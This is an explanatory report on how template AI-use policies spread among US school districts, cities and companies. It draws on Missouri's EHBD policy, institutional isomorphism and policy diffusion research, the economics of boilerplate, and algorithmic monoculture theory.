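# How Template AI Policies Spread Among Organizations, and Whether Sameness Helps or Harms

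## What a model AI policy is and how it reaches an organization

A model AI policy, or template, is a policy on artificial intelligence that one body publishes for other organizations to adopt as written or adapt. The body that writes and distributes it is the issuer, and an organization that takes all or part of it as its own rule is an adopter. The result is usually an acceptable-use policy, which sets out which AI tools the adopter's people may use, for what, and with what data. Demand for such policies rose quickly in the United States from 2023, once chatbots such as ChatGPT had reached classrooms and offices, and many school districts, cities and companies started from another organization's draft.

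By borrowing a model policy, a district with no lawyer on staff can quickly get text written by a lawyer and rely on someone else to track changes in the law. But an omission in that text may be copied into hundreds of manuals at once, the rule may suit the district badly, or the board may adopt it without anyone following it. Most of the direct evidence on how these gains and risks balance comes from the United States between 2023 and 2026, and it draws heavily on public schools because their boards post drafts and agendas online.

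Policy diffusion occurs when one organization's or government's adoption of a rule changes the chance that others adopt it. Institutional isomorphism is the tendency of organizations in the same field to become alike for reasons other than efficiency alone, such as demands from those with power over them, imitation under uncertainty, or shared professional standards. Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal rules and what its people do. Monoculture means that many organizations depend on one text, so they all have its errors and omissions at the same time.

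### Guidance, template, policy and statute

People often use "the state's AI policy" to mean any of several different kinds of text. California has most of them. A statute, Senate Bill 1288 of 2024, led the state to convene a working group on AI in education. In 2025 the California Department of Education issued guidance, which is official but nonbinding advice. On June 25, 2026, it posted a model policy that the working group had developed. In *Release of Model Policy*, Thurmond (2026) told superintendents that they did not have to comply with the model and encouraged them to modify it locally. The template does not govern any classroom until a local board votes for it. It then becomes an adopted policy, and a student or teacher can face discipline for breaking it.

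A state law can also require organizations to adopt a policy without dictating its wording. Ohio required every public district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and allowed them to use the model in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025). In Missouri, by contrast, Gowe and Morris (2025) found state guidance but no statewide policy, and two competing model policies from private bodies, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Missouri Schools*. KXCV (2025), a Missouri broadcaster, reported that state law leaves the rules to local school boards.

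School districts also distinguish policies from procedures. Osage Schools' *Board Policy and Procedures* quotes the Missouri School Boards' Association's definition of policies as values or principles that a board adopts to set the framework for what staff should do. Administrators then carry out the policy through procedures, which are more detailed and easier to change. AI templates for schools often come in pairs, with one text for the policy and another for the procedures.

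### From the issuer's draft to the local manual

Lawyers do much of the drafting. In *Policy Services*, the Missouri association (MSBA) credits its texts to school law attorneys and policy experts. Neola, a private company that sells policy manuals to school districts, has an outside law firm check its updates against each state's law. Some authors are not lawyers. When the Minnesota School Boards Association launched a template in 2026, a consultancy, Quantum Bridge Solutions, wrote the companion manual of procedures without pay, according to the association's *Model Policy on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

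Issuers then distribute the finished text in several ways. School boards associations tend to use subscription policy services, which send member districts a packet of new and revised policies a few times a year. The California School Boards Association (CSBA) included its AI policy, numbered BP 0441, in its June 2025 packet, and CSBA's *The future of AI in schools* encouraged boards to adapt the wording. The packet also included revisions to six related policies, on matters such as homework and academic honesty. According to CSBA's *Policy Services*, the association published more than 130 new and updated sample texts that year, so a board receives the AI policy as one of many. Other issuers offer a free download, send the text to clients as a law firm does with its alerts, or publish it because a legislature has ordered them to.

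Staff at the organization that receives a template fill in its blanks and choose among its options. A blank may be just the word "[DISTRICT]". One school board's copy of Neola's *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024) has a typed "x" beside an optional list of other policies that AI users must obey. Under the template's three short paragraphs, the superintendent may support AI use that fits the district's mission, users must follow the law and board policy, and violators face discipline.

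How freely an adopter can rewrite a template depends on the issuer's terms, which vary widely. The Minnesota association tells boards to adopt, revise or delete provisions as they see fit. Neola's clients may accept one, many or all of its proposed revisions, but Neola's *Wisconsin Local Update Overview and Comments* (2025) sets conditions on any other changes. If a district adds its own language or substantively departs from the template, Neola's warranty against legal challenges does not cover that language, its lawyers do not check it, and the company still owns the surrounding template text. Neola advises against adding local material at all. It also counts any old text that a district failed to update as "district-specific," so a board can lose warranty coverage by doing nothing. These terms give a cautious superintendent a solid reason to leave the wording alone, whatever the merits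 of a local change.

The policy then needs approval, by a vote of a school board or city council, or by an executive's signature in a company. In the Smithville district in Missouri, for example, Maus (2025), in *MSBA 2024 A & D Recommendations*, wrote to the board on February 19, 2025 about two packets of MSBA updates, the first and fourth of the 2024 series. Staff had missed the first packet, which contained the AI texts. Maus quoted two sentences of MSBA's explanation of its AI procedure, named a staff member to answer questions, and recommended approving everything as presented. The board could still make changes at two more readings, in March and April. The AI texts have a version date of April 2024, so they took about ten months to reach the board.

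After the vote, the text enters the local manual under a code number, with its adoption date, and the issuer begins to send revisions. Subscribers to CSBA's online manual can now apply updates to several policies at once. Revisions may add new duties. Neola's 2024 template does not require human review, but a district's policy under the same number, reproduced in Neola's *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2025), has required human review of all AI-driven decisions since it was revised in April 2026. A board can also decide to keep its existing text. BoardDocs, the software in which Neola's Wisconsin clients edit their manuals, has a "Last Reviewed" field that lets a district mark a policy as current without changing the text.

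### Who issues templates, and what they get for it

Membership associations issue templates largely because policy services are part of what members pay for. Prices are hard to find, but a comparison chart by MARE, the Missouri Association of Rural Education, lists MSBA membership for one district at $9,702 and its annual policy review at another $3,827. MARE, which charges a flat $500 for membership, competes with MSBA and did not date the chart, so the figures are a rough guide at best. The chart also lists a law firm's policy service at $12,500 for the first year and $2,000 a year after that, provided the firm is the district's primary legal representative. The scale of these services matters for any argument about monoculture, and MSBA's main rival in policy writing, Missouri Consultants for Education, reports more than 400 client districts.

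Employers' associations work in a similar way. One offers members its *AI/ChatGPT Sample Policy* along with unlimited phone support on personnel questions. Such members-only texts still turn up in public. For example, a library system's meeting files include an AI policy from HR Source (2024) with the notice "for member use only" in its footer.

Law firms use templates to find and keep clients. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, tells employers in its sample to coordinate with "your Fisher Phillips attorney" before putting the policy into force. Proskauer supplies drafting notes and an alternate clause, but warns private employers that its template does not account for differences in state and local law, which gives them a reason to call the firm. Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost (2026), a firm that advises schools, lets clients use its sample board policy only "intact" and for internal purposes.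 It forbids derivative works without written permission, even though boards are supposed to fit the policy to their own circumstances.

Neola sells AI policy development directly to school districts. Its pitch, in *AI Policy Development Built for K–12 Education*, is that district leaders must act quickly and need legally sound policies. Consultancies can gain less directly. In its launch letter, meant for every school board in the state, the Minnesota association thanked Quantum Bridge Solutions and printed the firm's web address.

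Unions and advocacy groups want to influence the rule itself. NEA's *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025), from the largest American teachers' union, opens by committing the district to innovative education and recognizing the potential of AI. Moms for Liberty's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, from a conservative parents' group, would require a parent's written, opt-in consent before any student could use AI in instruction. Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost's sample has the district obtain consent "when applicable" and for "certain AI services". A board that picks a template for convenience therefore also adopts its position on parental consent, perhaps without discussing it.

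Governments issue templates too. State education departments in California and Ohio did so after legislation, and cities and counties share theirs through groups such as the GovAI Coalition.

Issuers also distribute one another's work. *The AI Toolkit for K-12 Education*, a free online guide from the Missouri School Boards' Association, offers the association's own samples along with a sample policy and six other documents from Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost, a California firm. A Missouri district that looks to its state association may therefore get the firm's text.

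### A specimen: Missouri's policy EHBD

The Missouri School Boards' Association (MSBA) files its AI policy under the code EHBD, beside EHB, the policy on district technology. A district adopted MSBA's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) on September 26, 2024, and its copy ends with the line "© 2024, Missouri School Boards' Association" and a version number, EHBD-C.1A (04/24). Footers like this make it easy to trace text reuse (wording that two documents share), even when the adopter is anonymous, as it is here.

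Under the policy, the superintendent designates an AI coordinator, who is chiefly responsible for "regulating, monitoring, and adjusting" AI use and writes the district's AI Use Plan. The coordinator must know the privacy policy of every AI product in the district and review AI use at least once per school year. At least once a year, the district must give parents a summary of its AI use, along with any significant changes to the plan. It must also train all employees and students on the rules. Students who break the rules face discipline, and employees who break them can lose their jobs.

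MSBA calls this arrangement the "Missouri Model". The board sets a philosophy and strategy, and the coordinator handles the details in a plan that can change as new issues emerge. The toolkit describes the model as made for Missouri but applicable to all regions.

Under EHBD, employees and students may use AI only in accordance with the district's plan. The policy defines AI as any hardware or software that can adapt its output by applying probabilistic algorithms to input, plus the AI component of anything marketed as AI. Read literally, the policy bans a good deal of ordinary software in any district that adopts it but never writes a plan. It is hard to imagine anyone enforcing that ban, so the policy would probably have no practical effect there.

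MSBA also supplies a sample plan, coded EHBD-AP1. Smithville's draft of it, in MSBA's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, still has a blank line where the coordinator's job title should go. The sample contains eleven prohibitions. Some are specific, such as those against entering confidential data without the coordinator's approval or altering a person's image or voice without permission. The last, against using AI "to negatively affect the district", is vague. The coordinator keeps a list of approved products, and anyone who wants a new one must state its purpose, attach its privacy policy and terms of use, and explain why the proposed use is safe. In its covering note, MSBA tells districts that they are free to customize all of this and recommends consulting staff, students and parents first.

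Districts have filled the coordinator's post in different ways. The copy from September 2024 adds the sentence "The Superintendent will be the AI coordinator" to a paragraph that begins with an instruction for the superintendent to designate one. The Special School District of St. Louis County's *Artificial Intelligence Use Plan for Staff* (2025), in effect since July 22, 2025, assigns the role to the Chief of Student Services.

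Some local edits go further. A draft from Platte County, in MSBA's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, bears the footer "Portions © 2024" and the version number EHBD-C.1A.PLT. Most of its text matches the September 2024 copy word for word, but it omits the paragraph that has the coordinator work with the district's information security officer. It also changes the district's duty to "train all employees and students on" the policy's requirements to a duty to "provide employees and students the requirements", which the district could meet by emailing a PDF. The wording doesn't show whether the drafter meant to drop the duty to train, and a board member skimming a packet could easily miss the change.

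It is less clear how much MSBA itself rewrote EHBD in 2025. MSBA's letter with its first packet of that year lists changes on federal purchasing rules, whistleblowers and disputes over homeless students, but none on AI. Local reporters do describe an update. KMMO, a Missouri radio station, reported that Moberly's school board adopted an updated EHBD on December 9, and that MSBA's policy calls for schools to form a team of staff to regulate, monitor and adjust AI use. The April 2024 version gives those tasks to one coordinator, although MSBA's note on the sample plan already mentioned a team as an alternative. Shiner's *Columbia Board of Education passes updated AI policy* describes an MSBA policy that focuses on generative AI and still requires a coordinator, who writes "AI use plans" with criteria for choosing tools. The 2024 text covers all kinds of AI and calls for a single plan. Shiner's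 report is undated and neither outlet printed the new wording, so the move to a team and the narrower focus may be MSBA's revisions, a district's choices, or the reporters' paraphrase.

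## Sociological theories of why organizations adopt the same rules

A Missouri district that adopts the state association's AI policy but never writes the plan that policy requires still has a policy to show parents, insurers and reporters. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) used this kind of benefit to explain why organizations keep adding offices, programs and written rules even though earlier researchers had found that people often ignore them.

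The usual explanation for formal rules was that they coordinate complicated work, so organizations that have them do better. Meyer and Rowan accepted this and added another reason. People share beliefs about what a proper organization should have, and they rarely check whether those things work. An organization that has them gains legitimacy, which means that staff, funders and courts assume it is run responsibly. It can then get money and support more easily, and accusations of negligence are harder to press. They observed that a no-smoking sign protects an organization from such accusations whether or not anyone enforces it. An AI policy can protect an organization in the same way.

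Adopting such structures also takes little effort, because the parts lie "littered around the societal landscape" and need only assembling. But a general rule may not fit a particular case. A mandated curriculum may not suit a school's students, for example, and close inspection would make the mismatch public. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations therefore decouple, meaning that they keep the formal rule but let people do the work as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees mostly go along with this and take the paperwork at face value.

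Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where output is hard to judge. A high school graduate, for example, is harder to evaluate than a car. By this reasoning, AI policies that exist only on paper should be more common in school districts than in software firms whose clients audit how their data is handled.

Meyer and Rowan did not treat decoupling as fraud, and they took no position on whether it does harm overall. Staff who feel trusted may work hard to sort out problems informally, so a teacher who has never read the district's AI policy may still handle a cheating case sensibly. Their article offers six propositions and some ideas for testing them, but no original data.

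### Three pressures and the conditions for sameness

"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organizations alike when they share a field, meaning that they deal with the same regulators, suppliers and peers. Coercive pressure comes from a state or funder that can punish or withhold money, as when Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads people to copy peers who seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and carry them from one employer to the next. "Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling" (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews the theory and the research that followed.

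Legal pressure can lead organizations to adopt the same rules even when no law directly orders them to. Edelman, in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of grievance procedures for nonunion employees to the climate that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s created.

The theory predicts sameness only under certain conditions, which Powell (2023) summarized in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture named after the original paper. Where competition is fierce and weak performers fail, organizations in the same niche grow alike because only certain kinds survive. Elsewhere, they may grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one further condition holds: they answer to common regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or their professions are organizing or certifying members.

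Public school districts fit these conditions closely. They rarely go out of business, they have associations for boards and superintendents, and there is no agreed measure of a successful AI policy. DiMaggio and Powell also expected organizations to become more like others in their field when their managers take part in trade and professional associations. In Missouri, the association that school boards belong to also supplies the template. Some private companies face strong competition and others have few peers to copy, so the theory predicts less uniform AI policies among them.

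The evidence for isomorphism is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, most researchers assume that organizations in a field grow alike and study the pressures behind it, but few test the assumption. The original paper defined convergence as less variation on "some central dimension" without specifying which, and researchers have picked different ones. Among the studies Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite, Kraatz and Zajac found that American colleges' programs became less alike as the field matured. Meyer, Scott and Strang found more similarity in the upper administrative levels of US schooling than in the levels closer to classrooms. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that public organizations in the United Kingdom largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on common practices.

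The British result matters for AI policies because a mandate can produce compliance without similar content. Every Ohio district, for example, could meet the state's deadline with a different text. Beckert (2010) argues that the mechanisms behind convergence can also drive organizations apart. Templates can have this effect. A board that takes its cues from the teachers' union and one that takes them from Moms for Liberty both follow outside norms but end up with different rules on parental consent. Researchers have nonetheless used isomorphism to explain similarities among newsrooms' AI guidelines.

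### Evidence from city governments

Tolbert and Zucker's "Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations" (1983) is the classic test of whether adopters' reasons change over time. They studied when American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced patronage with examinations and formal rules for hiring city employees. It spread quickly in states that required it and gradually where cities had a choice. Among cities with a choice, characteristics such as size and the makeup of the population predicted early adoption but not late adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the reform to solve problems of their own, while later ones adopted it because a respectable city was by then supposed to have it.

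Tolbert and Zucker inferred that late adopters sought legitimacy from the fact that cities' measured characteristics had stopped predicting adoption. That could also happen if the remaining cities resembled one another or had needs that the data missed. Still, a change in what predicts adoption is hard to explain if every city was solving its own problem.

The same test would be harder to apply to AI templates, because subscription services blur the difference between early and late adopters. Hundreds of districts may receive a policy in the same packet, so the date of each vote depends partly on office routine. It would be wrong to read Smithville's delay as a sign of low need, since staff there had missed a packet.

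Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the reasons for adoption more directly. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. For every city, year and type of rule, they estimated the chance of adoption among cities that had not yet adopted. Each mechanism had its own measure:

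- **Learning** means adopting a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. Success was hard to measure city by city, so Shipan and Volden used the opportunity to learn, which was the share of the state's population already living under a local rule of that type.
- **Economic competition** means weighing what a rule will cost or gain the city relative to its neighbors. They added up the population of nearby cities without the rule, generally those within ten miles, and divided it by the city's own population. If neither a town nor the neighboring city five times its size restricts smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has more customers to lose.
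- **Imitation** means adopting a policy to resemble another government, whatever the policy achieves. The measure was whether the nearest larger city in the state already had the rule. For Oakland, that city is San Francisco.
- **Coercion** covered state laws on the same subject, especially those that barred local rules.

They put all four measures in one model and controlled for city characteristics, since neighboring cities may adopt the same rule just because their politics and economies are similar. They found evidence for every mechanism. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, as one would expect if officials who want to look like a leading city either act quickly or lose interest.

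Smaller cities appeared less able to learn from others, more exposed to competition, more likely to imitate, and more vulnerable to state coercion. Shipan and Volden's explanation is that larger cities tend to have bigger and more professional governments, which can study what happened elsewhere. This is the best evidence in this literature for worrying about small adopters of AI templates, but even a "small" city in the sample had 50,000 people, and many towns and school districts are far smaller. Shipan and Volden also acknowledge that their learning measure picks up some competition and imitation. They recorded only whether a city had any rule of a given type, grouping outright bans with much milder limits, so their results can't show whether anyone copied the wording.

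State smoking laws also used coercion differently, tending to discourage or forbid local rules, whereas Ohio's AI law ordered districts to write them.

### What each mechanism predicts for AI templates

The political scientists' list overlaps only partly with the sociologists'. Gilardi (2016) describes a consensus on learning, competition and emulation (another name for imitation). Coercion appears in both traditions, but Shipan and Volden have no separate measure of professional norms. Together, the two traditions imply different patterns for AI templates. The predictions below are inferences from the theories and have not been tested as a set.

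| Mechanism | Who adopts first | How much adopters edit | Fit with local needs | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Organizations with staff who can study others' results | A lot, wherever others had trouble | Good | Likely, since results were the point |
| Competition | Organizations that stand to gain or lose business | Mainly the terms that customers or vendors notice | Good for the market, uncertain for staff | Likely where outsiders can see it |
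| Imitation (mimetic) | Smaller organizations, soon after a prominent peer | Very little | A matter of luck | Small |
| Coercion | Everyone covered, close to the deadline | Enough to satisfy the mandate | Depends on who wrote the mandate | As far as someone inspects |
| Professional norms | Organizations with active ties to associations and lawyers | Within limits the profession accepts | Good for problems the profession recognizes | Likely where those professionals do the work |

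Competition probably matters least for school policies, since few families choose a district for its rules on chatbots. It could matter more for cities that buy the same software. Shipan and Volden note that governments have a reason to adopt one another's policies when uniformity itself benefits them, and cities that make the same demands could have more leverage over a vendor.

Light editing is weak evidence of why officials adopted a template. They may have been imitating others or responding to coercion, but they may also have wanted to save money, reasonably trusted the drafters' legal knowledge, or wanted to keep Neola's warranty. To identify imitation, a researcher would need signs that officials cared who else had adopted the text and paid little attention to what it did.

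The predictions about practice are also less fixed than the table implies. A rule that begins as a formality may gain force once it is someone's job to apply it. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson's summary of Edelman's later work, equal employment laws led organizations to change their formal structures first and their practices afterwards. An AI coordinator appointed to satisfy a template might eventually start turning down products, a change that a survey taken in the first months after adoption would miss.

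### Similar texts without copying

The main objection to all these theories is that organizations can end up with similar rules without copying anyone. Suppose two hundred school districts forbid staff to type student records into a chatbot. Federal privacy law covers education records in nearly all public schools, so the districts' lawyers could have written much the same rule independently. A shared problem can also lead to similar rules. Every district faced students using ChatGPT for homework at about the same time, and the number of possible responses was limited.

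Close adoption dates also don't show whether organizations copied each other. Shipan and Volden note that North Carolina gave localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before a state law blocked new ones. Localities passed 89 in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. The deadline was enough to cause the rush, even if no locality looked at another's rules. Ohio's deadline of July 2026 could have produced a similar cluster of AI policies.

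Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that two policies have a common source text. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest found in *Policy Diffusion* that the prevalence of smoking restrictions in the states a given state tends to follow predicted some of the ways people in that state described the restrictions. Ways of talking about a policy can therefore spread through public debate. Two AI policies may both promise "responsible use" because the phrase is common in that debate, even if they have no common source text. Gilardi also distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies become more alike for any reason.

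Das and Guha (2026) faced this problem in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, a study of the public lists that governments keep of their AI systems. They compared 17 such sources on 23 kinds of information that a list might request. They scored each pair's similarity by dividing the number of items both requested by the number that at least one requested. If designs were spreading, lists created within two years of each other might be more alike than those created further apart. Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the dates to see what chance would produce, and found no significant convergence. With so few sources, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. They explain that a positive result would not have proved copying either, because governments face similar administrative problems and have a limited vocabulary for describing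 AI. Showing how a design spread requires evidence of relationships among adopters, such as direct borrowing, technical assistance, shared professional networks or records of officials' decisions.

Some of that evidence is easy to find in AI policies. The best textual sign of copying is a feature that no law or practical problem would produce. MSBA's footers are the plainest examples. A clumsy addition, like the sentence about the superintendent in one district's EHBD, is nearly as good. Shared mistakes and odd phrases are stronger evidence of copying than shared sensible provisions, since independent drafters are unlikely to make the same odd choice.

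Researchers could also compare policies across issuers and states. Missouri districts live under the same state law but get policies from MSBA, Missouri Consultants for Education and others. If the law determines the wording, their policies should be similar whichever issuer they use. If the issuer determines it, policies should differ by issuer within Missouri, and Neola's clients in different states should have similar policies. This comparison isn't perfect, because districts choose their issuers, but it separates the explanations far better than counting similar sentences.

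Revisions provide another test. Suppose an issuer adds a requirement for human review, and its clients adopt it within months while neighboring districts with other issuers do not. A shared problem would not easily explain that difference, because the neighbors have the problem too.

Researchers who compared states' guidance on AI in schools found no link between the states' traits and the guidance's content. This resembles what Tolbert and Zucker found among late adopters, but it could also mean that the measured traits had little to do with what states needed.

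Even solid proof that an organization copied a policy doesn't show why it did so. Schneiberg and Clemens warn that institutional mechanisms are hard to tell apart, partly because of how studies are designed. The memo to Smithville's board shows that staff recommended MSBA's texts as presented, but not whether they trusted the association's lawyers, wanted to match other districts or were short of time. Interviews and board minutes could help identify the motive, as could experiments that vary what officials are told about a policy and about who else has adopted it.

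### Translation and local editing

Some organizational researchers think "copying" is too simple a description, because people rework an idea as they bring it into a new setting. Powell's lecture credits a group of Scandinavian scholars, including Czarniawska and Sevón, with studying this "translation of ideas". Das and Guha make the same point about governments, which may copy a template outright, take selected features, combine several models or give a shared idea a local meaning. If such reworking is common for AI policies, a count of organizations that started from one template will overstate how many have the same rules.

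How much a local edit matters depends on what it changes. Filling in the coordinator's job title customizes the template slightly but doesn't correct any errors in it. Platte County's small change to the duty to train people matters more than a page of local mission statements would. Editing can also make a policy worse, so evidence of translation doesn't show that the result fits local needs. Issuers' terms should affect how much adopters edit. If the translation account is right, boards that use the Minnesota association's template should therefore add more local wording than Neola's clients do.

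How much variation researchers find also depends on where they look. Meyer, Scott and Strang's finding about schools suggests that among districts using the Missouri Model, board policies will be more alike than coordinators' plans. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations with similar formal structures to differ most in daily practice. Two districts could therefore have identical EHBD policies but approve quite different chatbots, and a researcher who collected only the board policies would record the two districts as identical.

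## Formal arguments about shared rules: savings, common errors and lost experimentation

Two districts with identical AI policies save a round of drafting but share any flaws in the text. Economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have studied when that tradeoff is worthwhile, mostly for company contracts, hiring software and bank rules. They were not writing about AI policies, so their arguments apply here only where their assumptions hold.

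### Why standard terms spread and poor ones last

Kahan and Klausner's *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (1997) tries to explain why companies with expensive lawyers use so much of the same contract language. It argues that a term can become more valuable to each firm as more firms use it, whatever its content. Their companion article, *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996), divides this extra value into two kinds.

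Later users of a term get learning benefits from its past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on what the words mean, and lawyers and investors know the term. Current users also give one another network benefits, which come from the term's future use. While many firms keep the term, lawyers stay familiar with it and courts go on interpreting it as business changes, so each firm gains from lawsuits that other firms paid for.

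A firm choosing a term considers its own gains and ignores the benefits to others, so Kahan and Klausner saw no guarantee that firms would settle on the best terms. A good term can survive after it goes out of date because no firm wants to give up the benefits of common use. A poor term can become standard from the start. A term can also suit most firms while a large minority would do better with a second standard, which never gets enough users to become attractive.

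The evidence for the theory is respectable but narrow. Kahan and Klausner tested it on event risk covenants, clauses from the late 1980s that protected bondholders against events such as debt-funded takeovers. They found "moderate to strong support" for learning or network benefits and for switching costs. Klausner (2006), in *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law*, described reading the charters of 310 companies that had just gone public and finding no significant variety except in takeover defenses. This uniformity fits the theory, but it would also appear if one charter suited every company.

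Lawyers' own interests can also favor the standard text. A lawyer whose custom clause fails looks careless, but one who used the usual clause shares the blame with many colleagues. A superintendent who recommends the state association's AI policy has much the same protection. Kahan and Klausner borrow a model from the economist Jeffrey Zwiebel in which people stay with the standard even when an alternative is better on average and no riskier, because the market judges them against their peers and punishes very poor results harshly. In the model, only people with very good or very bad reputations try something new. Kahan and Klausner make no claim about how common this behavior is. *Revising Boilerplate* adds that whoever first revises a bad term is at a disadvantage, which discourages lawyers and bankers from acting alone.

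Only part of this theory applies easily to AI policies. When the Missouri School Boards' Association issued its AI texts in April 2024, few districts had lived with such a policy long enough to discover its problems, so the first adopters got a lawyer's drafting at a low price but little accumulated experience. Network benefits are also likely to be smaller than for contracts, since few lawsuits depend on the wording of a district's chatbot rules. The closest substitutes are trainers and advisers who know the text, and an issuer that keeps revising it.

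### An illustrative example with 1,000 adopters

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that 1,000 organizations each need an AI policy. If each writes its own in 40 hours, the total is 40,000 hours. If one issuer spends 400 hours writing a template and each organization spends 4 hours filling it in, the total is 4,400 hours. The template saves time once 12 organizations adopt it.

Now suppose that any text, whoever wrote it, has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and count each organization with a flawed policy as one failure. Among 1,000 organizations, separate drafts and a shared template both produce 50 failures on average. With separate drafts, if flaws occur independently, the standard deviation (how far results typically fall from the average) is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the total will almost always be between 30 and 70. With one template, there are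 either no failures or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 218.

Assuming equal quality probably underestimates the template. An issuer that spends 400 hours should make fewer mistakes than a busy administrator who spends 40. If the template's chance of a flaw is 1%, expected failures fall to 10. Adopters may also catch and fix the flaw. If each independently has a 30% chance of doing so during its 4 hours, a flawed template causes about 700 failures instead of 1,000.

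| Route | Total hours | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate drafts, 5% chance of a flaw | 40,000 | 50 | 7 | Almost zero |
| One template, 5% | 4,400 | 50 | 218 | 95% |
| One template, 1% | 4,400 | 10 | 99 | 99% |
| One template, 5%, with local checks | 4,400 | 35 | 153 | 95% |
| One template, 1%, with local checks | 4,400 | 7 | 70 | 99% |

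In this example, the template's quality matters more than local checking, and even the two together leave a small chance of about 700 failures at once. The checks also help less if adopters have the same blind spots. If every superintendent trusts the association's lawyers on the same clause, either nearly everyone catches the flaw or nearly no one does. The average number of failures stays the same, but the worst case goes back to 1,000. Adopters could still check more carefully and save time overall. If each spent another 10 hours on review, the total would be 14,400 hours, well under half of what it would take for each to draft its own policy.

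### Correcting a shared flaw

The example so far treats a flaw as permanent, but in practice an issuer can fix it once for everybody. *Corporation and Contract* (Hansmann, 2006) argued that this is the main reason to accept a standard text. Public companies in the United States can write almost any charter they like, yet they mostly accept the default terms of state law. Hansmann doubted that drafting costs could explain this, since small private firms often have customized charters and large public ones rarely do. Investors did not seem to insist on uniformity either, since they responded well when United Air Lines adopted a very unusual charter in 1994.

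On this account, companies benefit from the default because a third party will update it. Before 1963, Delaware law required holders of two-thirds of a company's shares to approve a merger. The state then lowered the default to a simple majority. If companies had written the old rule into their own charters, many would have needed a two-thirds vote to remove it. Hansmann also points to the American Institute of Architects, a private body that sells construction contracts and keeps them up to date, much as Neola and the school boards associations do with policies.

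A shared text also makes flaws easier to find. Suppose a flawed policy has a 1% chance each month of causing an incident that people notice. One organization with its own text would wait 100 months, on average, for the first warning. If 1,000 organizations share the text, about ten incidents will occur in the first month, and a single report to the issuer could lead to a fix for all of them. Sharing a text does not help with flaws that nobody notices, such as a missing duty to tell parents about a data breach.

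To see how much speed matters, suppose a flaw does harm for 24 months unless someone fixes it, and again assume a 5% chance of a flaw and no local checks. Without any fixes, using the template and drafting alone each lead to an expected 1,200 "adopter-months" of harm (50 adopters times 24 months). If the issuer learns of the flaw after 6 months and everyone installs the correction at once, the template's total falls to 300. If 200 adopters never install it, the total is 480, and those 200 account for half. If everyone takes ten months to install it, about as long as MSBA's first AI texts took to reach Smithville's board, the total is 800. Organizations that draft alone can also find their own mistakes. If they did so after a year on average, their total would be 600, which is lower than the template's 800 with slow corrections.

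Delaware's change applied immediately to companies that relied on the default, but a revised AI template usually takes effect only after each board votes to adopt it. An issuer that offers its template as a free download may not know who has the old version. Hansmann also warns that the third party can be badly informed or have its own purposes, as an issuer that sells legal advice certainly does. Even professional drafters do not always correct standard terms. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a book about a clause in government bonds, describes how such terms persist even after a court misreads them.

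### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a decision tool can do harm even if no single failure ever hits all its users at once. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator, who makes independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total quality of the two people hired.

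If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it a new assessment of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. After making its first hire, the committee may do better to meet again and rerank the remaining candidates than to hire the runner-up from its first list.

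The result requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list, which makes independent rankings valuable. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because a rival that makes more mistakes leaves better candidates behind.

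The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers its own evaluator, because it gains independence and loses no accuracy. As the algorithm improves, its extra accuracy eventually offsets the lost independence exactly, and a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either method. By the second condition, a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival uses one too, so both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although both would still be better off with human evaluators.

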